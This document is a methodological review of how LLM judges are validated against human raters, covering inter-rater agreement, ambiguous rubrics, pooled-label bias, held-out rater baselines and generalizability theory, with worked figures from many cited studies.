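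An astronomy study shows how little a single expert reference can settle. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, took research questions based on papers published up to 2020 and asked whether later papers had answered them. A non-expert and a professional annotation team each labelled 90 questions from the abstracts of later papers, and five models did the same:

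| Who agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| Five models and professional team | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Five models and non-expert | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

All five models agreed more with the professional team than with the non-expert. But a kappa of 0.17 from 90 items has a standard error of about 0.07, so the models' agreement with the team is not clearly higher than the non-expert's. The two newest models each had a kappa of 0.21 with the team, no higher than some older models.

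Mao treats a team of professional annotators as the expert, but they aren't necessarily astronomers. The study also used only one such team, so it can't show whether experts would agree with each other. On the 31 questions where the team was most confident, its kappa with the main judge, GPT-4.1, was only 0.11. Mao attributes this low agreement mostly to unclear label definitions. The team labeled 24 questions "not addressed", compared with the non-expert's nine, possibly because the team required stronger evidence to count a question as addressed.

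### When people rate the same text twice

A person's inconsistency limits agreement just as an LLM judge's random output does. If a person rates the same texts twice and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.6, no judge can be expected to correlate above √0.6, or about 0.77, with either set.

Human self-agreement, or how consistently one person rates the same text on different occasions, is rarely known. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no data on it in the benchmarks they used, although researchers routinely report it in essay grading and clinical diagnosis. Ratings of a text by several people can't replace this data, because their disagreements reflect both each person's inconsistency and lasting differences between people.

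In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts in language technology and IT scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. About three months later, the researchers asked experts to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while another 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point.

These percentages are all exact eighths, so they could come from as few as eight scores. In three months, an expert can also learn something new about a market or change their mind, and Lin and colleagues attribute the changes partly to real changes of opinion. A second rating after a week or two would measure random inconsistency better, though raters might remember some of their first scores.

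In Mao's study, the judge gave the same label to 93% to 97% of the questions when rerun at a temperature of 0. Mao didn't ask the human raters to label the questions twice, so the low agreement between them could come from different standards, individual raters' inconsistency, or both. No study described here measured self-agreement in experts and lay raters on the same texts, so it is unclear whether expertise makes people more self-consistent.

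### Separating expertise from pay and practice

Experts usually differ from lay raters in more than knowledge. They may get better pay, have more practice with the task or care more about the result. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), a study of how to find reliable crowd workers for rating summaries, warns that incomplete instructions and unfair pay can lower the quality of ratings even from qualified workers. The main comparisons all have at least one such difference:

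| Study | Groups | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues | Summarization researchers and crowd workers | Only the experts had a second round |
| *LongEval* | Freelance writers and crowd workers | They came from different hiring platforms |
| Szymanski and colleagues (2024) | Health specialists and lay raters | Specialists got a $75 gift card, lay raters about $12 an hour; specialists also had to explain their choices |
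| Chi and colleagues | Clinically trained and lay raters | Lay raters used an adapted rubric and saw three replies each, while each expert coded 60 |

Having to explain a choice could make any rater more careful, expert or not, so some of the gap between specialists and lay raters in the 2024 health study may come from the extra questions. Similarly, Chi and colleagues' experts had far more opportunity to learn to apply the rubric consistently.

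Other studies remove some of these differences. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts used the same criteria, scales and questions as the earlier crowd workers. Different questions therefore can't explain differences in agreement between the two groups, but practice and motivation still differed, because each expert made 1,050 annotations and was also an author of the paper. The study uses the experts' agreement with each other as the benchmark for LLM judges and crowd workers, because the experts sometimes reasonably disagreed.

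*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* comes closer to separating the effect of expertise from that of careful reading. The researchers, who were not specialists, coded the texts themselves, and on one dataset they agreed with the original experts more often than with each other. Careful reading without specialist training may therefore be enough for some tasks, although researchers coding texts for their own paper are not typical lay raters. Careful reading may matter more than expertise when raters check whether a comment fits a theme, as in the Amazon study, but it is harder for it to replace a dietitian's knowledge of what is dangerous for a person with diabetes.

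## How raters' reading of the guidelines affects agreement

Raters who read the guidelines carefully can still disagree, because instructions rarely settle every case. Even the Amazon study's three-point scale leaves room for different readings. Suppose a theme's description is that teams have shrunk and pay hasn't kept up with the extra work, and its representative comment is "Two people left in March and I now do all three jobs." The comment supports the first half of the description but doesn't mention pay.

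Two raters can read the same guidelines differently when a comment supports only half of a theme's description. One gives a 3 for "completely aligned" because everything in the comment fits the description. The other gives a 2 for "somewhat aligned" because they think the comment should support the whole description. Suppose 21 of 100 themes have a comment like this. On either reading, 68 of the others deserve a 3 and 11 deserve a 2. The lenient rater then gives a 3 to 89 themes, and the strict rater gives a 3 to 68. They agree on 79% of themes, with a kappa of 0.42, although neither has made a mistake.

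Claude 2.1 had almost the same figures in the Amazon study, with 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.41, but a single difference in reading can't fully explain them. In the example, one rater gives far more 3s than the other, which makes nominal alpha (0.38) lower than kappa. Claude's alpha was 0.42, so Claude must have used each grade about as often as the human raters did, with disagreements in both directions. Several different readings could have that effect, and so could ordinary mistakes.

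### Unforeseen cases and conflicting principles

Raters also meet cases that the guidelines don't cover. Some of the reference summaries in SummEval end with an invitation to read other articles, such as the football story's "click here" line. Fabbri and colleagues report that the experts treated these lines as invented information and lowered the summaries' scores for consistency as well as relevance. The football summary got 2.0 for consistency. But an invitation to click isn't really a statement that an article could support, so a rater could reasonably have lowered only the relevance score.

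Principles can conflict too. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good reply should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. A rater who puts accuracy first may prefer a reply that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours, while one who cares most about avoiding anxiety may prefer a reply that tells the user to relax and get enough sleep.

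Buyl and colleagues call raters' freedom in applying guidelines "alignment discretion", by analogy with judicial discretion. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or don't, and principles, which have to be weighed against each other. If a rubric lists helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness without ranking them, each rater has to decide how to weigh them.

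In two datasets of human preferences about safety, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. The older models GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set different priorities from people. Reward models, which learn to predict preferences from examples of people's choices, could match people's priorities closely. Examples can therefore convey priorities that the written principles leave out, but a model trained on them may also learn the annotators' arbitrary choices.

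Anthropic's early method for training models on a written list of principles used a model to compare pairs of answers. The model applied one randomly chosen principle at a time, so it could reach opposite verdicts on the same pair depending on the principle.

### SummEval's second round

The SummEval experts' alpha rose from 0.413 in the first round to 0.713 in the second, so their disagreement relative to chance fell by about half.

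Fabbri and colleagues report no change to the guidelines between the rounds. Instead, the experts could see each other's scores and rechecked those that were more than two points apart. If two experts were within a point of each other, only the third looked again; otherwise, all three did. The researchers also encouraged them to discuss contested summaries when necessary.

Rechecking the largest disagreements is an efficient way to raise alpha, because the version used here squares the distance between scores. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 have an average squared distance of 6, while scores of 5, 5 and 4 have one of 0.67. Correcting a single 2 to a 5 therefore removes as much disagreement as correcting a 4 to a 5 on nine items.

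Re-rating therefore produced the rise, though it is unclear how much discussion contributed. The study doesn't report how many scores the experts changed or why. Some changes probably corrected obvious mistakes, which was one aim of the second round. In other cases, an expert may have accepted a colleague's reading or simply moved towards the majority. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that risk and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

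The experts probably still read the guidelines differently in many cases. Two people who disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins will usually differ by one point, and the second round didn't target such small gaps. The experts also still disagreed most on relevance and coherence. The alpha of 0.713 measures how well three people agreed after comparing their scores, so it is a poor guide to how well a new rater could apply the instructions. Measuring that would have required the experts to rate new summaries independently after their discussions.

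### One difficult boundary in a codebook

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (September 2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, traced much of the disagreement in their study to the boundaries between particular categories. They collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who had challenged an answer. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled every reply. One expert labelled 320 of them using the codebook from the judge's prompt, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of those 320.

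The judge had most trouble with a label for what happened to the model's original claim. The model could maintain it, modify it by softening it, abandon it or replace it with another. The table shows kappa for this label and the others:

| Label | Two people (100 replies) | Judge and first person (320 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim, four categories | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Original claim, kept or dropped | 0.67 | 0.67 |
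| Whose authority the reply relies on | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Attitude to the user's challenge | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Type of supporting evidence | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Explicit apology | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The second row merges "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced". One of the study's examples shows why people confuse the first pair. A model had answered that the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989. After a challenge, it replied that the wall didn't exactly fall but was opened on that date. The study's label is "modified", but "maintained" would also be reasonable, since the date didn't change.

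Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the same two raters reached a kappa of 0.91 on explicit apologies, where they could point to the words that decided the label.

Alnasser and colleagues also compared the judge with the two people on the replies where both people gave the same label. The judge matched 44.9% of these labels with four categories and 85.2% with two. The 44.9% is surprisingly low and may be an error. The two people agreed on 69 of the 100 replies, so the judge matched 31 of their shared labels. If it also matched the first person on half of the other 31 replies, it matched that person on about 46% of the 100. It would then have needed to match the first person on 82% of the remaining 220 replies to reach the published 70.9% for all 320. Chance is unlikely to explain such a gap, because the 100 replies were a stratified sample of the 320.

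The kappas are better evidence, although the kappa between the two people has a standard error of about 0.07. Merging the categories raised kappa by 0.13 for the two people and by 0.15 for the judge. The similar gains suggest that much of the disagreement came from the fine distinctions in the codebook, more than from any weakness of the judge.

Merging the "maintained" and "modified" labels also loses information. The judge labeled 65% of replies as maintaining the model's claim and 18% as modifying it. The combined 83% is more reliable than the split, but it doesn't show how often models soften a claim under pressure.

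### Identical wording, different readings

People and a judge can read the same text differently. In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) gave two biology experts the same prompt as their judge, GPT-4o. The task was to decide whether model-written texts correctly described 27 steps from five biological pathways. On whether a text named the right input molecules, alpha was 0.93 between the experts but only 0.41 and 0.49 between each expert and the judge. This means the experts disagreed with each other on one of the 27 steps, while each disagreed with the judge on about seven or eight.

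Dobrowolska and colleagues went through the labels with the experts and found that the judge and the experts had applied the guidelines differently in two cases. When a step involved a temporary complex of several molecules, the judge accepted texts that named the molecules separately, while the experts wanted the text to name the complex itself. When a step involved a whole family of molecules, the experts accepted one member as an example of the family, but the judge did not. The prompt called for specific references, "for example in the appropriate complex", which supports the experts on complexes and arguably the judge on families.

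Correcting the judge's overall severity wouldn't help, because the judge was too lenient in one case and too strict in the other. The experts probably agreed because they shared conventions from their field that the prompt didn't state. A more concrete question depended less on such conventions. When the experts and the judge checked whether a known error was still present in 20 texts, every pair had an alpha of at least 0.90, or at most one disagreement.

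Sometimes the LLM judge and the human raters are given different wording. SummEval's published definition of fluency rules out capitalization errors, but the rating form that Fabbri and colleagues gave both experts and crowd workers asked only whether sentences were "well-written and grammatically correct". That may be why the experts ignored the missing capitals in the benchmark's lower-case summaries. Copying the judge's instructions from the rating form would make the comparison fairer.

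### When more than one rating is correct

Both a 2 and a 3 are defensible for the half-supported comment. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, and the paper's final version calls them rating indeterminacy. Most validation studies use forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable option.

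Making raters choose a single score can rank the worse judge first. In the example of 100 themes, suppose the strict rater's scores are the reference labels, so the 21 half-supported themes are labelled 2. Judge A gives those themes a 3 and scores the other 79 correctly, so it matches 79% of the labels. Judge B gives the half-supported themes a 2 but gets ten of the clear themes wrong, so it matches 90%. If the rater could mark both 2 and 3 as acceptable for the half-supported themes, Judge A would score 100% and Judge B would still score 90%.

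Collecting more forced choices doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 30% of raters consider one online comment definitely toxic and the other 70% consider it definitely not. For a second comment, every rater finds both answers reasonable, and 30% pick "toxic". Both comments are rated "toxic" by 30% of raters, but 30% would accept that answer for the first comment and 100% would for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless raters have an option for every set of answers they could find reasonable. In this example, adding a "maybe" option would be enough.

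The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

In the earlier version, which judge best matched people's decisions depended on information that forced choices don't provide. Its data on toxic comments contained no response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If they never would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges, making the same decision as people on 61% of comments, compared with 6% for Mistral Small. If they would have 30% of the time, Mistral Small led Sonnet by 84% to 55%. Under both assumptions, Sonnet had the highest simple agreement with the majority label.

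At an assumed rate of 40%, Mistral Small's score reached 100%, but probably not because it was a perceptive judge. It would get that score if it called nearly every comment toxic and the assumption made nearly every comment count as toxic. Response sets can therefore give a judge a high score for favouring an answer that raters merely tolerate. They suit ambiguity that nobody can remove, but if the person who wrote the guidelines had one reading in mind, it is better to write that reading down.

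### Criteria that change during rating

Raters may also revise their standards as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who graded a model's outputs with a thumbs up or down while building automatic checks for those outputs. As they graded, they redefined some criteria and changed which ones they used, which the researchers call criteria drift. One participant discovered rules that weren't in the prompt, and another thought everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Several wanted to go back and change earlier grades.

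A rater who changes their reading of the guidelines partway through and doesn't rescore earlier items leaves a set of labels based on two standards. If a rater switched from the lenient reading to the strict one after 40 of the 100 themes, about eight half-supported comments would keep their 3s. A judge that applied the strict reading perfectly would then match only about 92% of the labels. The study didn't measure agreement, so it shows that drift occurs but not how much drift lowers agreement in practice. Researchers could check for drift by having raters rescore some of their earliest items at the end.

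### What clearer rubrics achieve

There is little direct evidence on whether clearer rubrics improve agreement. The high agreement on apologies and known errors shows that people and judges can apply a concrete criterion in the same way. But those questions were also easier, so the results don't show how much agreement on difficult questions would improve with better wording.

Guerdan and colleagues simulated giving raters a "maybe" option. One rating per item with this option was enough to choose a judge as good as one chosen with three ratings per item without it. The benefit may be smaller with real raters, since some will use "maybe" to avoid a hard decision.

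*Who Validates the Validators?* compared checks based on criteria the researchers chose with checks from a fully automatic system. On product descriptions, the researchers' criteria led to four checks that caught 73% of the bad outputs. The automatic system used nine checks and caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. On a medical task, both systems caught 33%. The two systems also selected their checks differently, and members of the research team had graded the outputs, so the improvement on product descriptions may partly reflect criteria tailored to the graders' own standards.

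Training raters to use a rubric doesn't always work. The psychiatrists' agreement was low even after 90 minutes of joint preparation. Rewording a rubric can also affect judges unpredictably. In Sunkavalli's essay study, even a paraphrased rubric changed the judges' order of severity. A better test would have separate groups of raters score the same texts, one group with the old wording and one with the new, and run the judge with both. For the half-supported comment, the new wording could be "Give a 3 only if the comment supports every claim in the description."

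## How combining human ratings affects a judge's score

When several people rate the same text, researchers usually combine their ratings into one pooled label, such as the mean, median or majority vote, and compare the judge with that. A judge usually agrees more with the pooled label than with a typical member of the group. Some studies compare this higher figure with the agreement between two people and conclude that the judge matches or beats human raters. This comparison favors the judge, because only the judge was measured against a pooled label.

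### How pooling removes individual errors

Suppose three people and a judge rate ten summaries (the ratings are made up):

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Person B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Person C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
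| Judge | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each of the three people differs from the other two on two summaries, so any two people agree on six of the ten. The judge differs from the majority on three summaries, which makes it worse than any of the people, and it matches each person on only five. Yet it matches the median rating on seven, which looks better than the six on which two people agree. When two people are compared, the errors of both lower their agreement. The median leaves out each person's errors because the other two people outvote them, so only the judge's own errors lower its agreement with the median.

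For correlations, a formula gives the size of the effect:

correlation with the average of k people = correlation with one person / √(r + (1 − r) / k)

Here r is the average correlation between two people's ratings. The formula works for a judge, and also for a person whose own ratings are not in the average. If r is 0.40 and a judge also correlates at 0.40 with each person, it correlates at 0.52 with the average of three people and at 0.59 with the average of ten. A study with a larger panel will therefore report a higher figure for the same judge.

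Real ratings follow the formula closely. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 samples of second-language speech, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.39. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.62 between one rater and the average of the others, and the actual correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.62 across ten criteria. An automatic scorer that correlated at 0.50 with the average would look better than a human rater if compared with 0.39, but worse if compared with 0.62.

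An average of human ratings still contains some error, which limits how closely a judge's scores can correlate with it. As with a person's self-agreement, the limit is the square root of the reliability, so an average with a reliability of 0.75 has a limit of 0.87. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the reliability itself as the limit, which is too low.

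### Claims that judges agree better than people do

Ozturk Birim and colleagues report that their sixteen managers had an average rank correlation of 0.158 with one another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average. They conclude that Claude agrees with the group more consistently than any single expert agrees with another, but one pair of managers agreed more closely, at 0.88. The two reported figures also aren't comparable, because one measures agreement with individual managers and the other measures agreement with their average. By the formula, a manager should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other fifteen, and Claude about 0.33 with a single manager. Claude probably did agree with the managers better than a typical manager did, by 0.72 to 0.34 against the average or 0.33 to 0.16 against a single manager. All of these figures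 come from only ten pieces of advice.

Averaging the experts' ratings also explains almost half of the judges' lead on endorsement in Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support. The judges' kappas with the average of two experts were 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.40 between the experts. If the kappas behave like correlations, the judges' figures would fall to about 0.53 or 0.54 with a single expert. These are still higher than 0.40, but well inside the wide interval around it.

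The best-known claim that an LLM judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other doesn't depend on pooling, because Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual votes. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, but this difference would be less than two standard errors even if all the votes were independent. Haldar and Hockenmaier reach the opposite conclusion from the same benchmark, with an alpha of 0.478 between people and 0.396 between people and GPT-4. Their agreement percentages are 82.7% between people, which is close to Zheng and colleagues' figure without ties, and 67.1% between people and GPT-4, which is close to the figure with ties, so they may have handled ties differently in the two comparisons.

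Some fair comparisons do favour the judge. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared each of 36 people's ratings with the average of the others', and GPT-5 had a higher correlation with the group than 29 of them. GPT-5 agreed with the group about as well as the averaged ratings of two randomly chosen people did.

In other studies, judges agree with individual raters about as well as the raters agree with each other, even without a pooled label. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the kappa between the judge and individual annotators was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judges' kappas with each of the five experts were 0.66 to 0.88, similar to those between experts.

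### Three software benchmarks with a fairer baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three benchmarks from software engineering, using the judge that had done best in each original study:

| Task | Items | People per item | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

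A commit message is a programmer's note on a change to the code. Raters scored how well it described what had changed and why.

He and colleagues measure the gap between people and a judge in three ways, all with ordinal alpha. The raw gap is the agreement among people minus the judge's agreement with their median. The matched gap gives people the benefit of pooling too, by comparing each person's ratings with the median of the others. The pairwise gap treats the judge as an extra rater and is the average agreement between two people minus the judge's average agreement with one person. A positive gap means that people agree better than the judge does.

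In the table below, the last four columns show each judge's agreement with the median:

| Criterion | People with each other | Held-out person with the rest | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
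| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages: what | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

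On two criteria, the choice of human baseline changes whether the model or the people score higher. For explaining why a change was made, GPT-4's correlation of 0.75 is higher than the 0.69 between pairs of people but lower than the 0.78 for a held-out person. For readability, Mistral Large's 0.28 is higher than the 0.23 between pairs but lower than the 0.40 for a held-out person. The original study of commit messages, *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), compared GPT-4's correlation with the average of six people to the correlations between pairs of people. According to He and colleagues, the study took the similar figures as evidence that GPT-4 was comparable to a human evaluator.

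The matched gap still favours the judge slightly, because the judge is compared with the median of the whole panel and the held-out person with the median of the remaining raters. With three raters, only two remain, and their median removes little error. The pairwise gap avoids both problems. By that measure, people do better than the original judges on all nine criteria, by 0.04 to 0.31, and only the readability gap could easily be due to chance.

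All 27 scores of the three newer models are significantly below the held-out person's, and only eight are higher than the original judge's. This doesn't prove that the newer models understand code less well, because they ran with prompts chosen for the older judges, and alpha also falls when a judge is merely stricter or more lenient than people.

CodeVisionary, a system in which several copies of GPT-5.4-mini discuss their scores, did better on some criteria. It matched the held-out person on conciseness and scored 0.52 on readability, compared with the person's 0.40. But it scored only 0.02 and 0.09 on fluency.

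He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which doesn't use a pooled label. It measures how far the judge's ratings are from each person's, on a scale where random ratings score 0 and people's ratings score 1. Items count more when people agree on them. Opus 4.8 had the highest score for what had changed (0.79), and an older open model, QwQ-32B, had the highest for why (0.91). The score is less useful for readability, where people's ratings were barely closer to each other than to random ones.

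### Why contested items flatter the judge

An overall figure mixes items on which everyone agrees with items on which people are split. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, therefore grouped items by how well people agreed. One of their datasets asks whether one sentence follows from another, and five people labelled each item. They ran Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times per item and took its majority verdict:

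| Items | Alpha between people | Alpha between Claude's majority and people's |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Claude seems to match people overall only because it scores so well on the items the human raters disagree on. Elangovan and colleagues showed by simulation that even random labels can seem to outperform people on such items.

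The cause is how the items were chosen. Suppose two people each call a summary good or bad by tossing a coin, and a researcher keeps only the summaries on which they disagree. Their agreement on those summaries is zero. A third person who also tosses a coin always matches one of the two, and so agrees with each of them half the time on average. The third person looks better only because the researcher didn't use their verdicts to select the summaries, and an LLM judge has the same advantage.

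He and colleagues expose this effect with two controls. In the first, one human rater takes the judge's place, and the other raters determine which items count as contested and provide the human baseline. If this rater also appears to beat the others, the selection of items can produce a lead like this without any special skill. The second control splits six raters into two groups of three, using one group's ratings to determine which items are contested and the other group's ratings to provide the pooled label and the baseline.

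The first control explains GPT-4-turbo's largest lead, which was on content, for summaries that all three people had scored differently. The model's alpha with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, and the held-out person's alpha was close to zero, so the model led by 0.43 in both languages. But a person in the judge's role also led, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the summaries used for that control, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

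Pooling human ratings explains more of GPT-4's lead on contested commit messages. For why a change was made, GPT-4's alpha with the median human rating was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among people. A held-out person reached 0.57, and splitting the panel reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03. GPT-4 still had a small but significant lead of 0.07 in the pairwise comparison, which does not correct for how the items were selected.

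Choosing items on which everyone agrees has the opposite effect, because it sets human agreement to 1.00 by definition. When He and colleagues chose the items without using the held-out person's ratings, that person's alpha on unanimous commit messages was 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why, and GPT-4's was still significantly lower. But for readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest items shrank from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. The gap between 1.00 and 0.83 in Elangovan and colleagues' data is probably too large as well, because a sixth person would not have matched the other five every time.

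### Choosing the right comparison

The right baseline depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Do people share a standard that a judge could learn? | People with each other |
| How well does the judge predict a panel's verdict? | Judge with the pooled label |
| Can the judge replace one rater? | Judge and a held-out person, each with the same remaining people |
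| How many raters is the judge worth? | Judge and groups of different sizes, each with the rest of the panel |
| How much could a better judge improve? | Judge's correlation with the average rating, and the square root of that average's reliability |
| Is the judge better than a person on contested items? | Judge and a held-out person, on items that other people's ratings selected |

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human raters. The test holds out each rater in turn and compares how well that rater and the judge represent the remaining raters. The judge passes if it does about as well as the held-out rater in at least half of these comparisons, with some allowance for its lower cost.

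In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. Their test draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and calculates alpha before and after. It repeats this on 300 random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples.

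With a step-by-step prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and alpha rose in 49 of those 71. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Results depended heavily on the task. On SummEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha fell from 0.90 among the human raters to 0.61 or lower with every judge.

Passing the test means little when the human raters hardly agree, because replacing one noisy label with another changes almost nothing. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

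Agreement with human raters can't show that a judge is more accurate than they are, because an error that most raters share becomes part of the pooled label. Showing this requires correct answers from another source. One of Omar and colleagues' datasets, a set of small photographs, has such answers, and people were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

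## How much each source contributes

Most of the studies in the earlier sections measured one source of variation at a time, and they used different texts, judges and raters, so it is hard to compare how much each source contributes. Generalizability theory provides a way to estimate the contributions of several sources from a single set of scores. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972, and it is now standard in educational measurement. In the simplest design, every judge scores every item. The method then splits the total variance of the scores into variance components, one for each source and one for each interaction between sources.

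### A model of one score

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, describes a design in which several judges score the same items repeatedly, under several wordings of the instructions. The model for one score is:

score = average + item + judge + wording + (item × judge) + (item × wording) + (judge × wording) + (item × judge × wording) + run

Every term after the average is a deviation. The item term is how far above or below average the judges as a whole score this text, and the judge term is how much harsher or more lenient this judge is than average. An interaction such as item × judge is one judge's particular response to one text. For example, Qwen gave a score of zero for political risk when Best Buy's managers discussed tariffs. The run term is whatever changes when the same judge scores the same text again with the same wording.

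Whether a component counts as error depends on the use of the scores. Severity doesn't affect a ranking, but it matters a great deal for a pass mark. The theory therefore has two reliability coefficients. With J judges, R runs each and a single wording, they are:

rank reliability = item / (item + (item × judge) / J + run / (J × R))

absolute reliability = item / (item + judge / J + (item × judge) / J + run / (J × R))

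Each term in the formulas is the variance from one source. With one judge and one run, the two formulas give the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the intraclass correlation.

### Twelve judges and 977 essays

Sunkavalli's 12 judges marked each of 977 Portuguese essays three times at a temperature of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The marks had these variance components:

| Source | Variance | Share of total | Standard deviation in points |
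|---|---|---|---|
| Essay question | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge × question | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Run | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |

The question and the essay together make up the item variance, which is 836 + 13,716 = 14,552. The judges' responses to particular questions and essays come to 245 + 3,471 = 3,716. With one judge and one run, rank reliability is therefore 14,552 / (14,552 + 3,716 + 1,877) = 0.72. Absolute reliability also has the judge variance of 4,048 in the denominator, which lowers it to 0.60. The same steps give the figures for other designs:

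| Design | Rank reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One judge, three runs | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| One judge, unlimited runs | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Two judges, one run each | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Three judges, one run each | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Running one judge three times takes as many calls as running three judges once each, but it averages out only the run variance. Using three judges also averages out differences in their severity and in their particular responses. Even unlimited runs of one judge would be less reliable than a single run from each of two judges.

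A study that only repeats runs of one judge will report a much higher figure. Two runs of the same judge would have an average correlation of about (14,552 + 3,716) / 20,145 = 0.91, because the judge's particular responses recur in every run and count as signal. That figure is right for someone who will only use this judge and wants to know how stable its marks are, but 0.72 is the better guide for claims about the essays themselves. Kishore finds a similar gap in simulated ratings, where alpha between runs was 0.91 to 0.94 but rank reliability was only 0.74 once differences between models and wordings counted as error.

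### Why reliability is not accuracy

An error that all the judges make on the same texts becomes part of the item term. If every judge gave extra marks for length, the item variance would usually rise, and so would both reliabilities. Kishore built such a preference into the simulated model ratings but not into the human ones. The models' average rating was highly reliable and correlated at 0.88 with the human average, but it favoured longer answers by 0.23 points on a 0 to 5 scale for each standard deviation of length. Only a direct test for length revealed this.

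In Sunkavalli's study, the average score across all 12 judges and all three runs has a rank reliability of 0.98. This average's correlation with the human scores should be about 0.58 by the previous section's formula for averages, compared with 0.52 for a typical single judge. Unlimited judges of the same kind would raise it only to 0.59, because adding judges can't remove errors in the human scores or errors that the judges share.

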